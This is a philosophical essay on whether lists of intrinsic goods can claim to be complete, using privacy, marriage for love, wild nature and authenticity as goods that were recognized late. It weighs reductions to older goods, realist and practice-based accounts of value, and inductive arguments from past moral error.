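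Movements can be wrong. American temperance campaigners won a constitutional ban on alcohol in 1919, and the country repealed it in 1933. In the same period, eugenicists persuaded many states to sterilize people they considered unfit. An important difference from abolitionism is that the people eugenicists sterilized had almost no say, whereas abolitionists and freed people spoke for those slavery had harmed.

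### Conditions that recur

One condition the better cases share is that someone must be free to live differently, or at least to refuse to go on as before. Mill wanted the law and public opinion to leave people this freedom, and the freed workers had to take it from reluctant employers.

People also need a way to report what they have found. Mill told nobody about his depression at the time, partly because he thought his father would not understand. He later found an exact description of it in poems by Samuel Taylor Coleridge, which he had not read when he was depressed. Wood and her supporters had to invent the term they needed.

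Finally, somebody has to listen and be able to respond. Mill tried to persuade his friend John Roebuck that cultivating the feelings was worthwhile, but Roebuck thought that using the imagination to do so only cultivated illusions. Another acquaintance, John Sterling, had thought of Mill as a "manufactured man" until he heard him discuss Wordsworth, and the two became close friends. For centuries, wives whose husbands raped them could describe what had happened, but the courts did not treat it as a crime.

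These conditions favor some goods over others. One person can try living alone or marrying for love, but nobody can try a life of honor without a group that shares the code. Heng (2024) argues in *Moral change* that acting on some values means neglecting others that conflict with them, so a society that experiments freely with individual choice may learn little about ways of life that depend on everyone's obedience. Wild nature is at a different disadvantage. A freed worker could tell an employer what was wrong with the terms of work, but a forest cannot tell anyone what losing its trees is like, and it may not experience the loss at all.

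## Are the new goods only old goods applied?

Abolitionists and freed people agreed that freedom was good but differed over what it required. Perhaps all the newly recognized goods are likewise applications of old ones. Suppose an old list already included autonomy (governing one's own life), friendship, beauty and knowledge. Privacy could then be autonomy over who may watch us, and the love match could be autonomy plus friendship. Wild places could be good for their beauty and the knowledge we gain from them, and self-expression could be a use of autonomy that often creates beauty. On this view, recognizing these goods added nothing to the list, just as discovering antibiotics did not add a new good beside health.

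A reduction shows that a supposedly new good is an older, more abstract good applied to new circumstances. If the reductions succeed, the argument from past omissions fails because its third premise, that no entry on the old lists covered the new goods, is false.

The objection that privacy is only autonomy applied assumes a list of goods that includes autonomy, but neither Aristotle nor Ross lists it. Reducing privacy to autonomy therefore does not show that their lists are complete. Aristotle knew a version of the idea, since he reports in the *Politics* that democrats think freedom means living as one likes, and he disapproves.

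### Deepening old concepts

Moody-Adams (1999), in *The Idea of Moral Progress*, gives a general reason to expect that new goods can be reduced to old ones. She holds that moral progress in belief is a deepening of our grasp of concepts we already have, such as justice. If a moral insight required a totally new concept, she argues, other people could not understand it and it would not spread. She concludes that past societies went wrong because they refused to examine what they were doing, not because they lacked some moral idea.

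Some moral concepts are recent, however. Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight* (2025), an interview with the philosopher Matthew Congdon, mentions "genocide", which the Polish jurist Raphael Lemkin coined in 1942, and "sexism", which two American women coined in the 1960s by analogy with "racism". Lemkin could explain his word using old ones like "people" and "destroy", so Moody-Adams is right that a new concept needs links to familiar ones. But his concept went beyond the old prohibition on murder. The 1948 Genocide Convention also covers taking a group's children by force and giving them to another group, which may kill nobody. People already knew that this wronged the parents. Lemkin's concept added that it could help to destroy a people, and so implied that a people's survival matters in its own right.

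Moody-Adams could answer that "justice" covered this all along. That may be true, but then "justice" covers so much that no one could have known from the word alone what to look for.

Her explanation of past failures also fits slaveowners better than it fits parents. A father who forbade his penniless son to marry for love may have examined the question carefully. *The dynamics of moral progress*, a reply to her, argues that moral progress comes mainly from changes in social and economic conditions and in what people are in a position to know.

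### Two tests of a reduction

It is easy to look back from a new good and find some old one that resembles it. Two tests can help to separate real reductions from resemblances:

1. Could a careful person who held the old list have derived the new good beforehand, without hindsight?
2. Does the old good explain the whole of the new one's value, or only part of it?

In the first test, we may tell the person new facts but not what later generations concluded from them. Email passes easily, because someone in 1800 who thought it wrong to read other people's letters would have thought the same about their email once we had explained what email was.

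The test would be too strict for mathematics, where a theorem follows from its axioms even if mathematicians take centuries to notice. A proof eventually shows that the theorem followed and that nothing incompatible with it did. We rarely have anything like a proof about goods, so we need to ask whether the old value could just as reasonably have developed in another direction. In *Premise one*, an essay on how people's values change, Ammann (2023) describes a child who hates all violence and might grow up to be a pacifist, or might decide that only a state with a monopoly on force can keep the peace. Ammann argues that if a change could have gone differently, it was a real change in values and not just the unfolding of an existing one.

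The second test holds the old good fixed. Ammann describes a man named Garry who learns to love poetry, and considers the suggestion that he has only found another way to get pleasure. Suppose a pill would give Garry the same pleasure. If he would still lose something by giving up poetry for the pill, pleasure explains only part of poetry's value.

### Privacy as rights over person and property

Thomson's reduction of privacy is the most fully developed. She begins her 1975 article, also titled *The Right to Privacy*, with police who use an X-ray device to watch a man through the walls of his house. The police could truthfully say they had let him alone, since they never touched him or went near him. So the right "to be let alone" does not explain what they did wrong.

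Thomson's explanation is that Smith has rights over his own person, including a right not to be looked at. He waives it when he walks down the street but not when he stays at home. Similarly, if someone uses such a device to see a picture in your wall safe, he violates your rights as the picture's owner. Her "simplifying hypothesis", as course notes from Pomona College call it, is that everything we put under the right to privacy already belongs to some other right. Warren and Brandeis had described their own proposal in a similar way, opening the 1890 *The Right to Privacy* by calling the protection of person and property a principle "as old as the common law" that judges sometimes have to define anew.

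According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thomas Scanlon replied to Thomson that he had no general right not to be looked at. He thought such a right would be too broad for any workable system. In his view, societies set up zones, such as the home, where people can act without watching for observers, and different societies may draw the boundaries differently. The Pomona College notes on Scanlon give the example of a borrowed picture in a hotel safe. A snoop who looks at it with an X-ray device violates your privacy, even though you own neither the picture nor the safe. He also violates your privacy if he peers into your bathroom while you are out.

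Scanlon's reply suggests that Thomson's reduction fails the first test. Hardly anyone had listed a right not to be looked at before she needed one to explain privacy. But part of her view has an old precedent. The rabbis of the Talmud debated whether looking into a neighbor's courtyard counts as damage. Some people had therefore gone from protecting property to restricting what others may see many centuries before anyone could know where the idea would lead.

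Thomson's reduction of privacy to other rights works less well for information. She denied that people have a right against gossip, however hurtful, and thought that freedom of the press usually outweighs any right not to suffer distress from what newspapers print. But newspaper gossip was Warren and Brandeis's main complaint, so her reduction depends partly on leaving out what was newest about privacy.

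Lever (2011), in *Privacy, Private Property and Collective Property*, adds that people may use property rights to protect their privacy. The novelist J. D. Salinger could not stop a former partner, Joyce Maynard, from selling letters he had written to her, but as their author he could forbid anyone to publish them. He wanted to keep them confidential, not to share in the profits. He had no property right in the life they had shared, so he could not use property rights to stop her memoir.

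Autonomy may explain the value of privacy better than property does. According to *The right to privacy unveiled*, many philosophers who reject Thomson's reduction regard the right to privacy as a right of control, which they count as a form of autonomy. But if a man secretly watches a woman at home for years, tells nobody, and never affects anything she does, she still makes all her own decisions, so she loses no autonomy in that sense. Defining autonomy to include control over what others know about her would cover the case, but only by adding privacy to the definition.

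James Rachels defended privacy differently in *Why privacy is important* (1975), arguing that we need control over who knows what about us to have different kinds of relationships with different people. A patient tells her doctor things that she does not tell her employer, and close friends are close partly because of what they share. He objected that Thomson's comparison of the body to property misses the connection between being seen naked and physical intimacy. His account gives a good reason to treat privacy as a distinct right. But it makes privacy valuable for the sake of relationships, which were on many old lists, so it weakens the claim that privacy is a missing *intrinsic* good.

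### Wild nature as an occasion for humility

In *Ideals of Human Excellence and Preserving Natural Environments* (1983), Thomas Hill described a rich man who bought a house with a garden and a huge old avocado tree. The man wanted more sun and less yard work, so he cut everything down and covered the yard with asphalt. Hill found this disturbing, but doubted that appeals to the rights or intrinsic value of plants would explain why. He suggested asking instead what sort of person would do such a thing. He answered that people who see nature only as a resource probably lack humility, because they measure everything by its importance to themselves and those close to them.

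People could derive a concern for nature from humility long before 1983. In the Book of Job, God speaks of rain on the empty wilderness to humble Job. The author evidently thought that a man who understood his place would see that the world was not all made for him.

Hill's account does less well on the second test. It explains what is wrong with the man who laid the asphalt, but if lightning burns down a forest that nobody has ever seen, no one has been arrogant. Anyone who thinks the world is worse without that forest needs something besides humility to explain why. And if humility consists in recognizing that other things matter apart from us, it presupposes that some of them do. Hill's account therefore cannot replace an entry for wild nature on the list of someone who believes that plants have intrinsic value. This is not a fault in his argument, since he was not trying to prove or disprove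 that they have it.

### The love match and authenticity

The love match is the best case for the objector. In 1643 John Milton, whose wife had recently left him, published a defense of divorce. He started from Genesis, where God makes a companion for Adam because it is not good for him to be alone. Milton inferred that the main purpose of marriage was "a meet and happy conversation", meaning good company, and that a couple who could not have this should be free to part and remarry. He had derived much of the later ideal from the old good of companionship, about a century before the date many historians give for the love match.

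Companionship and free choice may not explain all of the value of marrying for love. By 1976 most American students would not marry someone they did not love, even if the person was otherwise ideal. Such a marriage could be freely chosen and companionable, so these students thought it would lack something else. The objector can add "love" to the old list, as Frankena did. But the ideal is that love should be the *reason* two people marry, which is a way of combining the goods on the list rather than an additional good.

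Ross listed virtue and pleasure as goods, and he listed the allocation of pleasure to the virtuous separately because he thought the combination had a value of its own. A list can therefore include every component of a good and still omit the good itself. Finnis avoids this problem by stipulating that his list already covers any combination of its seven goods.

Authenticity resembles integrity, which people valued much earlier, but the two can conflict. A monk who took his vows sincerely may discover at forty that he is not suited to the life. Authenticity then gives him a reason to leave, despite the reason integrity gives him to keep his word. People also could not have derived Herder's ideal from integrity, even by thinking carefully about it. Count Evrard had plenty of integrity when he copied another nobleman, but it gave him no reason to be original.

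### Replacement, development and refinement

Ammann distinguishes three ways in which values change. In value replacement, a new value takes the place of an old one on the same question. In value development, someone adds a value without giving up another, as when a person who values courage comes to value compassion too. In value refinement, someone comes to hold a more detailed version of the same value. Her example is a woman who thinks honesty means not making false statements and later decides that it also rules out misleading people with true ones.

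She is describing individuals, but the distinction also applies to societies. Limits on looking into a neighbor's house refined older protections of the home. A general right over personal information was a development, since people added it to the protections they already had. Herder's ideal replaced the older one of imitating saints. Marriage for love was a refinement for couples who already valued free consent and companionship, but for landed families it replaced the belief that a good match is one that benefits the family. The value of unseen nature was a replacement for anyone who had agreed with Sidgwick, and a development for people who had never considered the question.

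The objection succeeds only if all of these changes are refinements of old values. Even then, a refinement supports the objection only if the old value gave more reason for that change than for any other.

### Coverage and guidance

Suppose a sixteenth-century father finds "autonomy" on a list of goods and learns that it means self-government. He could approve of it wholeheartedly. He might say that a free man governs his own household, so a priest who secretly marries a man's daughter to the bailiff violates the father's autonomy. He might add that locking the door on a lovesick girl of seventeen protects her autonomy, because her passions are governing her.

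The US Supreme Court reads the same word differently. In *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015), which recognized a right of same-sex couples to marry, it called personal choice about marriage "inherent in the concept of individual autonomy". The father and the court could both endorse the list and still disagree about every marriage that came before them. To settle their dispute, someone would have to add that each adult, daughters included, may choose whom to marry. But that addition is the supposedly new good, which listing "autonomy" was meant to make unnecessary.

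Even judges in the same country can interpret an abstract term in opposite ways. In 1986 the US Supreme Court held that the constitutional right to privacy did not invalidate Georgia's law against sodomy, but it overturned that decision in 2003 (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

The more abstract an entry is, the less it omits and the less guidance it gives. A list containing only "whatever makes life go well" would leave nothing out but would be useless. A police officer can tell fairly clearly what a specific entry like "freedom from unwarranted search" forbids, but that entry does not cover a neighbor with a telescope.

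Buchanan and Powell discuss a similar trade-off in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*. They refuse to tie moral progress to a fixed set of norms, because people have so often been wrong about morality, and they expect critics to complain that this is "humility at the price of vacuity". Nussbaum tries to avoid both problems by keeping the entries on her list fairly general and leaving each country to specify them through its own debates. This makes her list less likely to omit a good, but a country can still omit one when it specifies an entry, for instance by holding that bodily integrity does not apply within marriage.

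## Were the new goods discovered or made?

New goods tend to appear when people start to live differently. Warren and Brandeis defended privacy after photographers and daily papers began to expose people in new ways. Wages let servants marry without waiting for a father's land. The Americans who campaigned for wilderness mostly lived in cities. If these goods had been there all along, it seems odd that people noticed them just when machines and money had changed their circumstances.

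A value realist, who holds that what is good does not depend on what anyone thinks or does about it, can reply that new conditions let people discover goods that already existed. Galileo saw the moons of Jupiter in 1610 because Dutch spectacle makers had recently learned to combine lenses. The lens trade explains why he found the moons then and not a century earlier, but they were already there. Likewise, a man with his own wages can find out what it is like to marry for love, and a woman with enough to eat can appreciate a forest without wishing it were a field.

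But the timing fits two other explanations equally well. The new conditions may have created the goods, just as they created newspapers. Or they may only have changed what people like, in which case nobody learned anything about what is good.

### Huemer's argument from convergence

In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, Huemer (2016) uses the history of moral opinion to argue for moral realism. Debunkers say that our moral beliefs come from genes, emotions and culture, none of which is a reliable guide to objective facts. Huemer replies that debunkers cannot explain why societies have become more liberal. He uses "liberal" for a broad outlook that treats people as moral equals, respects the dignity of the individual and opposes needless coercion and violence.

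Every country made slavery illegal within about two centuries. No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800, and about half are now. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. Huemer grants that the fall in violence had many causes, but thinks a change in values was one of them.

He argues that these changes came too fast for genes to explain. Openly racist laws lost their respectability in the United States within a few decades, and there is no reason to think that racists had started having fewer children. The aristocrats of the past are evidence against the idea that we have genes that make us liberal once we are safe and prosperous, because they were both and still oppressed everybody else.

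Culture can change quickly, but Huemer asks why so many cultures changed in the same direction. Industry may have made slavery unprofitable, but that would not explain votes for women or the decline of torture. If each change had a separate cause, it would be a coincidence that they all fit one coherent outlook. He thinks the simplest explanation is that liberalism is correct and that people have some ability to recognize moral truths by reason, as they do in mathematics.

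Huemer thinks most people's beliefs stay close to those of their society, and even the few reformers see only slightly further. John Locke argued for tolerating other religions but not for tolerating atheists. Once Locke's view had become normal, later reformers could extend it. Huemer thinks reformers usually win in the end because they tend to reason better than their opponents and to have more influence.

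The coincidence is smaller than Huemer makes it, because a single cause, such as schooling, might make people less willing to accept slavery, torture and dictatorship all at once. Countries also did not reach these views independently. Some governments gave up the slave trade because Britain had bribed or threatened them, whereas the astronomers in Huemer's comparison, in Egypt and Japan, can each check an estimate of the earth's age. Huemer also gives most of the credit to writers, professors and other influential people, although enslaved people knew that slavery was bad without their help.

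Huemer's argument also supports realism about some new goods more than others. Choosing one's own spouse and not being spied on both fit a liberal outlook very well. But nothing in his definition of liberalism concerns wild nature, so someone could accept his whole argument and still think wild nature is good only for what it does for people.

### Explaining moral progress without moral facts

Leffler (2023), in *Contingency, Sociality, and Moral Progress*, agrees with Huemer that moral progress has happened but objects to his explanation, which relies on moral facts that cause nothing and that we know by rational intuition. Leffler argues that culture and psychology strongly influence our moral beliefs. If those influences have no connection with such facts, our beliefs could match the facts only by luck. If there is a connection, it needs explaining, and he doubts that any good explanation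 of moral progress will include facts that cause nothing.

If trade between countries makes them more peaceful by leading their people to think better of each other, then peace should tend to follow trade, and social scientists can check whether it does. Huemer's theory, by contrast, does not predict when or where a reformer will see a new moral truth.

Huemer replies that mathematical facts do not cause anything either, and we know plenty of them. This shows that facts without effects can be known. But mathematicians can check each other's proofs, and nobody has a comparable way to check whether an unseen forest is good. A realist might do better to say that moral facts do have effects, in which case the badness of slavery could itself have helped to end it. Leffler accepts that his argument does not apply to the view that moral facts have effects.

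The commentary *Moral progress as a counter-attractor* (2026) criticizes another explanation of convergence, that cultures become alike because people everywhere select practices that seem useful to them. It objects that people have sometimes given moral status to outsiders, or stopped punishing criminals cruelly, against their narrow self-interest. This is a good objection to explaining everything by usefulness. But the commentary credits these changes to empathy, reflection and institutions, which are also psychological and social causes, so an explanation of progress may need more than self-interest without needing independent moral facts.

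Sauer, in *Moral Teleology* (2023), goes further and denies that there is any convergence to explain. Like Huemer, he thinks that societies tend to improve morally, though he doesn't claim that improvement is guaranteed. In his account, growing populations, technology, science and social movements push societies toward better norms, which institutions then preserve. But he thinks there is strong evidence that people in all cultures and periods have shared the same basic values. If societies never disagreed about those values, realists cannot argue that moral facts brought them into agreement.

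Huemer could point to Aristotle, who described capturing slaves as a kind of hunting or war. Sauer and Huemer could both be partly right if people everywhere valued fairness and loyalty within their own group but disagreed about who belonged to it. In any case, agreement on basic values does not settle what to think about the new goods. Sidgwick and the young G. E. Moore had much in common but disagreed about whether beauty that nobody sees is worth anything.

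### Progress as solving problems

In *Moral Progress* (2021), the philosopher Philip Kitcher, a pragmatist in the tradition of John Dewey, explains progress without assuming that there is a moral truth people are getting closer to. He measures progress by the problems people have overcome. Similarly, medicine makes progress when doctors learn to cure a disease, even though nobody has a complete description of perfect health.

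Kitcher's main examples are the abolition of chattel slavery, wider opportunities for women and the growing acceptance of same-sex love. In such cases the people who suffered were ignored or had learned to accept their place. Kitcher wants societies to find these problems more systematically. He recommends that everyone affected discuss them using the best available information, try to understand each other, and look for an outcome they can all tolerate.

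The difficulty is deciding what counts as a problem. A sixteenth-century father whose daughter had secretly married thought he had a problem, and he saw a law that let him disinherit her as the solution. Kitcher can answer that nobody had asked the daughter. A realist will then ask why anyone should have, and will suspect that the answer is a moral fact about her equal standing. Kitcher could say instead that ignoring people tends to cause further trouble, but this is a weak reason to listen to people too powerless to cause trouble.

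Kitcher's account works well for privacy. Newspapers and cameras created a problem, and Warren and Brandeis proposed a solution, so ancient lists of goods were not wrong to omit privacy. But a wife who had no privacy from her husband had a problem long before 1890, and a society that ignored her missed something. Wilderness is much harder for the account to explain. Kitcher's discussions could include hikers and displaced villagers, and someone could speak for the animals. But if a forest that nobody will ever visit burns down, it is not clear who has a problem.

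### Goods that need a practice

Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law and morality, thought that people create some goods and can still be mistaken about them. In *The Practice of Value*, Raz (2001) argues that some values exist only if social practices sustain them, or once did. Opera came into being when people began to compose it, perform it and go to hear it, and he thinks excellence in opera came into being with it. He finds it hard to believe that Joseph Haydn, in transforming the string quartet, discovered a form of excellence that had existed unnoticed. Another of his examples is "monogamous marriage between partners chosen by each other", which is close to the love match.

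For Raz, a practice is necessary for such a value but not sufficient. A whole society can keep up a practice that is worthless or evil and think it good. People have to use ordinary argument to find out whether a practice is good, and majority approval does not settle the question. Opera is good because of, for instance, how it combines words and music, not because audiences approve of it. A practice can create bad things along with good ones, as when close friendship makes betrayal possible.

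Raz also denies that a value holds only in the society that created it. Once it exists, he says, it "bears on everything, without restriction", and it can outlast the practice. The Greeks who staged the first tragedies are long gone, but we can still recognize what is excellent in their plays.

Not every value depends on a practice in this way. Raz makes exceptions for simple sensory pleasures, the beauty of nature, the value of people themselves, and many "enabling" values such as freedom, whose point is to let people pursue other goods. People can be free even if nobody in their society has thought of freedom as a value.

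Christine Korsgaard, one of three philosophers who commented on Raz's lectures, starts from Immanuel Kant's idea that the fundamental feature of human beings is the power to set ends. In *The Dependence of Value on Humanity* (2003), she concludes that humanity is the ultimate source of value. This makes social practices less important. If she is right, opera matters because people make it one of their ends, and whatever people cared about before opera existed mattered for a similar reason.

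A realist could object that it was always true that opera would be good if anyone composed it. On this view, composers made the operas and discovered that they were good. Raz could answer that a new art form has no definite standard of excellence until people have practiced it for a while, and that the standard keeps changing, as it did for novels during the Victorian period. This dispute makes little difference to a list of goods. On either view, Aristotle made no mistake in leaving out opera, unless he meant to list everything that could ever be good.

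Opera is an easy case, though, because nobody opposed it before it existed. Parents did oppose marriages their children arranged for themselves, so it matters whether those parents were wrong. Raz answers partly that different forms of marriage can be good by different standards, just as a Byzantine church can be excellent because of features that would spoil a Gothic one. An arranged marriage that joined two families well need not have been a failed love match. But freedom could be good without a new practice. When Elizabeth Paston's mother beat her to make her accept a husband, Elizabeth lost something that was already good in 1449, whether or not the love match yet existed as a distinct good.

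### Applying this to privacy and wilderness

Privacy divides in a similar way. Being able to get away from other people looks like one of Raz's enabling values, because the Roman who sent his slaves to the far end of the house benefited from their absence without a theory of privacy. But some relationships that privacy protects depend on practices. A patient can confide in a doctor only where there are doctors and people expect them to keep secrets. If James Rachels was right that privacy matters because it lets us have different kinds of relationships, part of its value grew as people invented new kinds.

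Privacy, as Warren and Brandeis described it, is the best candidate for a good that people made, but a realist can reply that it was discovered. Perhaps it was always bad for someone to have strangers examine her private life, and nobody mentioned it because strangers could not do so on a large scale. The new danger would then have led people to notice a good that already existed. This reply is plausible for exposure that hurts or humiliates people, which would presumably have hurt an ancient Athenian too. It is less plausible for a right over personal data, because hardly any such data existed in ancient Athens.

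Raz is closer to the realists on wilderness. He thinks mountains are beautiful independently of any social practice, but that people need concepts and sensitivities from their culture to appreciate that beauty. Cronon's claim that wilderness is a human creation may therefore be true of the appreciation but not of the beauty itself.

But Raz does not go as far as Moore did in 1903 or Routley in 1973. He holds that values have little point if nobody can appreciate them. A painting that no one will ever see may be good, but its value is unfulfilled, and he would presumably say the same of the beauty of a forest that will never be seen. Korsgaard's view seems even less compatible with the value of such a forest. If value comes from humanity, people can give a forest value by caring about it for its own sake, but it is hard to see how the forest could have been good before people existed.

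A mere change of taste is also most believable for wilderness, because the mountains stayed the same while people's lives changed. It is a poor explanation of why wives objected to husbands who were violent at home, because being beaten hurts regardless of taste. Still, a change in taste can accompany a discovery. Someone who comes to enjoy forests may look at them more carefully and notice something that was good all along.

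### What follows for a list of goods

The table shows what each answer implies for an author who claimed a list was complete, assuming no other entry covers the new good.

| The new good was | An old list that omits it | A list drawn up today |
|---|---|---|
| Discovered | Was false when its author wrote it | May be false now |
| Made | Was true in this respect, until the good came into being | May be true now and become false later |
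| Only a new taste | Has not been shown to omit anything | Has not been shown to omit anything |

The argument from past omissions depends on the view in the top row, because its third premise is that the omitted things were already good when the old authors wrote. Huemer expects today's moral beliefs to contain mistakes too, and he doesn't claim that we know "the precise or complete moral truth". If even the best reformers understand only a little more than their neighbors, someone drawing up a list of goods today has probably missed something.

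If people make goods, a present list is less likely to be incomplete. But Raz thinks that a good can outlast the practice that created it, so a list drawn up today could still leave out goods that people made centuries ago and then forgot. If medieval monasteries or the armies of the *Iliad* created some real form of excellence, it would still be one today, and a list of only what people now admire would omit it.

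If Kitcher is right, completeness is a doubtful aim for a list of goods. The list would be more like a doctor's list of treatments, which nobody expects to cover diseases that do not exist yet. Whoever writes the list of goods could still be at fault for missing a problem that people already had, and could look for such problems by asking people who had no part in drawing it up.

The bottom row does not support a claim of completeness either. If the love of wild places is only a new taste, it does not show that older authors were wrong to ignore wilderness, but their lists, and ours, could still leave out other goods.

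## Does the record show that present lists are incomplete?

If the newly recognized goods were already good before anyone named them, then some people who claimed to have a complete list were wrong. Their mistakes might suggest that anyone who claims this now is wrong too. Philosophers of science have argued about a very similar inference since the 1980s.

In 1981, Larry Laudan attacked the idea that a scientific theory's success shows that it is at least roughly true. He listed theories that worked well in their day but that scientists later abandoned, among them the humoral theory of medicine, the phlogiston theory of burning, and the theory that light is a vibration in an invisible ether. If so many successful theories turned out to be false, the success of present theories is weak evidence that they are true. This argument is the best-known form of the pessimistic induction.

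Kyle Stanford's version, in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), fits lists of goods better. Scientists often accept a theory because they have ruled out its rivals, but that works only if they have thought of all the serious ones. Stanford argues that they repeatedly failed to do this. Charles Darwin, for example, explained heredity by supposing that every part of the body sends tiny particles to the reproductive organs. According to Stanford, Darwin never considered that parent and child might resemble each other because both developed from the same inherited material. Someone who says that nothing outside his list is good has likewise ruled out only the candidates he thought of.

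The induction supports a milder conclusion about goods than about theories. Past omissions are a reason to doubt that a list of goods is complete, but not to doubt the goods already on it. Chemists who accepted oxygen had to give up phlogiston, whereas someone who adds privacy to a list can keep knowledge and friendship on it.

### Is modern inquiry better?

A common reply to Laudan is that science is now much larger and better than when people believed in phlogiston. Ludwig Fahrbach argued in 2011 that at least 80% of all scientific work had been done since 1950, and that the most successful theories had been stable throughout that time. The failed theories Laudan cites mostly come from the small early part of science. Stanford answered that peer review and competition for grants make scientists less willing to pursue unusual theories.

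Moral inquiry has grown and improved too. Many women and many descendants of enslaved people now publish on what makes a life good, and societies have often missed goods because nobody asked such people. But Fahrbach's reply also depends on lists of goods being stable, and they have not been. Frankena, Finnis and Nussbaum published lists within forty years of one another that differ on honor and wild nature, and Finnis later revised his.

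*On the Shoulders of Giants* (2005), a blog post about philosophy's "apparently dismal history", notes that philosophers disagree with one another more than scientists do, and that some are still Kantians, so not all of them reject the past. Later generations therefore have less of a consensus to overturn. This gives little support to anyone who claims to have a complete list of goods, because they must already explain why other careful people have drawn up different ones.

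Philosophers can also consult their own track records. In *Worrisome Skepticism about Philosophy*, Frances notes that many philosophers know they have failed to answer serious objections to their beliefs. He concludes that they are either irrational to keep those beliefs or at fault in some other way. This applies most directly to an author like Finnis, who has already had to correct a claim of completeness.

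More information does not necessarily remove the causes of error. In their book chapter *A Pluralistic, Dynamic Conception of Moral Progress*, Buchanan and Powell cite research on motivated reasoning and on how people keep false beliefs after seeing them corrected. They think this research should stop us from complacently assuming we are immune to the moral errors of earlier generations.

### Arguments from past wrongs

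In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, Williams (2015) argues inductively that our society is probably committing some serious, large-scale wrong without knowing it, because nearly every other society has done so. Most of those societies oppressed people because of their race, sex, religion or parentage, exploited foreigners, or tortured prisoners, and many of those responsible sincerely thought they were doing right. The Romans prided themselves on being civilized because they had abolished human sacrifice, but they still kept slaves and crucified people.

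Williams grants that some generation may eventually get everything right, but he expects that generation's parents to have gotten nearly everything right. His own parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted. He also says that he is not a historian and is largely giving his own impression.

His disjunctive argument does not rely on history. Suppose someone is 95% confident of each of 15 claims, for instance that legal abortion is not a moral catastrophe and that the high American imprisonment rate is not one. If the claims are independent, the chance that all 15 are true is 0.95^15, or about 46%, so this person should think that at least one of them is probably false.

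The result depends heavily on whether the errors are independent. If each claim again has a 95% chance of being right, the chance of at least one error is 54% if the errors are independent, 75% if no two of them can occur together, and only 5% if they all occur together or not at all. Williams thinks that assuming independence makes his estimate too low, because some of the possible errors are opposites. For example, we may be punishing criminals too harshly or too leniently, but not both. But a single mistake about whose interests count could produce several of the errors at once, which would lower the chance of at least one error.

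Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, also argues from history that people made widespread moral errors even about matters on which they were very confident, so by induction we make similar errors. He stresses that the errors were correlated and biased. Averaging a compass's readings corrects for a needle that wobbles equally to either side of north, but not for a compass that has been reset to point in the wrong direction. Similarly, philosophers who share a blind spot will not find it by comparing their intuitions.

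Beckstead answers four objections:

1. Past errors were mostly self-serving prejudices. He replies that present people may have such a prejudice against future people, who cannot defend their interests.
2. Past errors came from a lack of information, and we have much more. He cites the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's finding that people tend to reach moral judgments by feeling and look for reasons afterwards, so they can replace a refuted excuse with a new one. Information can also fail to sink in. Typical Americans thought that foreign aid took about 20% of the federal budget, when it took less than 1%.
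3. If morality depends on what people would want under ideal conditions, past people may have made few errors by their own standards. He thinks it counts against such a theory if it cannot recognize their errors.
4. Philosophers are less prone to error than other people. He agrees that they may be somewhat less prone to it, but points out that Aristotle endorsed slavery and that Kant defended atrocious opinions about women.

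Beckstead admits that his answer about information is speculative. His answer about philosophers is stronger, because philosophers also wrote most of the lists of goods.

But Williams and Beckstead are writing about wrongs, and people can do terrible wrongs even when their list of goods is complete. A slaveowner who prized his own freedom knew that freedom was good. Correcting his mistake means extending freedom to more people, which adds nothing to the list. Williams describes seven kinds of mistake that a society could be making, including mistakes about who has moral standing, what is healthy for people, and how to weigh one person's interests against another's. None is a failure to recognize an intrinsic good. Someone can also miss a good without wronging anybody. For example, a man might treat everyone justly but see no point in play except as rest from work.

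Past wrongs are evidence of missing goods only if people committed some of them *because* they failed to recognize a good. A likely example is the removal of Indigenous children from their families in Canada and Australia. Some of the officials believed they were giving the children a better life, and they saw no value in the survival of the children's own people. But they also disregarded the love between parents and children, a good people had long recognized, so it is hard to say how much of the wrong came from failing to recognize a good. Wrongs are much easier to document than missing goods, and most of Beckstead's evidence is not evidence that lists of goods are incomplete.

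### The debate about unknown goods

Philosophers of religion have discussed missing goods more directly. William Rowe described a fawn that is trapped in a forest fire and suffers for several days before it dies. No good that we know of seems to justify God in permitting this. Rowe inferred that probably no good at all would justify it, and concluded that a perfectly good and all-powerful God probably does not exist. Critics known as skeptical theists reply that some good we do not know of might justify it. An atheist can also accept that reply, since it rests on the limits of human knowledge.

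One of these critics, Alston (1991), observes in *The Inductive Argument from Evil and the Human Cognitive Condition* that nobody had the concepts of gravitation or electromagnetic fields until physicists developed them. He calls it "an irresistible induction" that more remains for people to discover, and asks why values should be an exception. He thinks someone could write a history of how people came to grasp values, although "the archeology would be a more difficult and delicate task".

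In 1996, Howard-Snyder turned this thought into what he called the Progress Argument. As an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism* summarizes it, people have learned a good deal about which things are intrinsically good, and there is no good reason to think this progress has ended, so we are now ignorant of some intrinsic goods. This is very close to the argument from past omissions.

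As summarized there, the argument has a gap. Suppose a child has found nine Easter eggs and doesn't know how many her parents hid. She has no good reason to think she has found them all, but it doesn't follow that there is a tenth. If she found the ninth a moment ago, that is some evidence of more, while an hour of fruitless searching would be evidence against it. Howard-Snyder needs a reason to expect further discoveries, and Alston offers only a comparison with physics. Physicists can test whether a new concept predicts anything, but nobody has an equally good test of whether something is intrinsically good.

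### Why known goods are not a random sample

Rowe defended his inference by comparing it to ordinary generalizations. Someone who has met many pit bulls, all vicious, has reason to think pit bulls in general are vicious. Alston replies that this generalization works because we already know temperament often goes with breed. We would not conclude that all pit bulls are male because the ones we had met were male. We have no comparable knowledge of which features goods are likely to share, so we cannot generalize from the known goods to the rest.

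Howard-Snyder (2009), in *Epistemic Humility, Arguments from Evil, and Moral Skepticism*, argues that the goods we know are not a random sample of all goods. Random selection gives every member of a group an equal chance, but any goods we lack the concepts to understand had no chance of being among those we know. The sample could be random only if we had the concepts for every good, and he thinks it would be extraordinary luck if evolution had given us all of them.

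A nonrandom sample can still be representative in some respect. In Howard-Snyder's example, Microsoft's employees are representative of humanity in their planet of origin but not in their income. In the debate about God, the relevant respect is whether a good could justify permitting terrible suffering. Even if known and unknown goods were alike in that respect, the unknown ones would still be missing from our lists.

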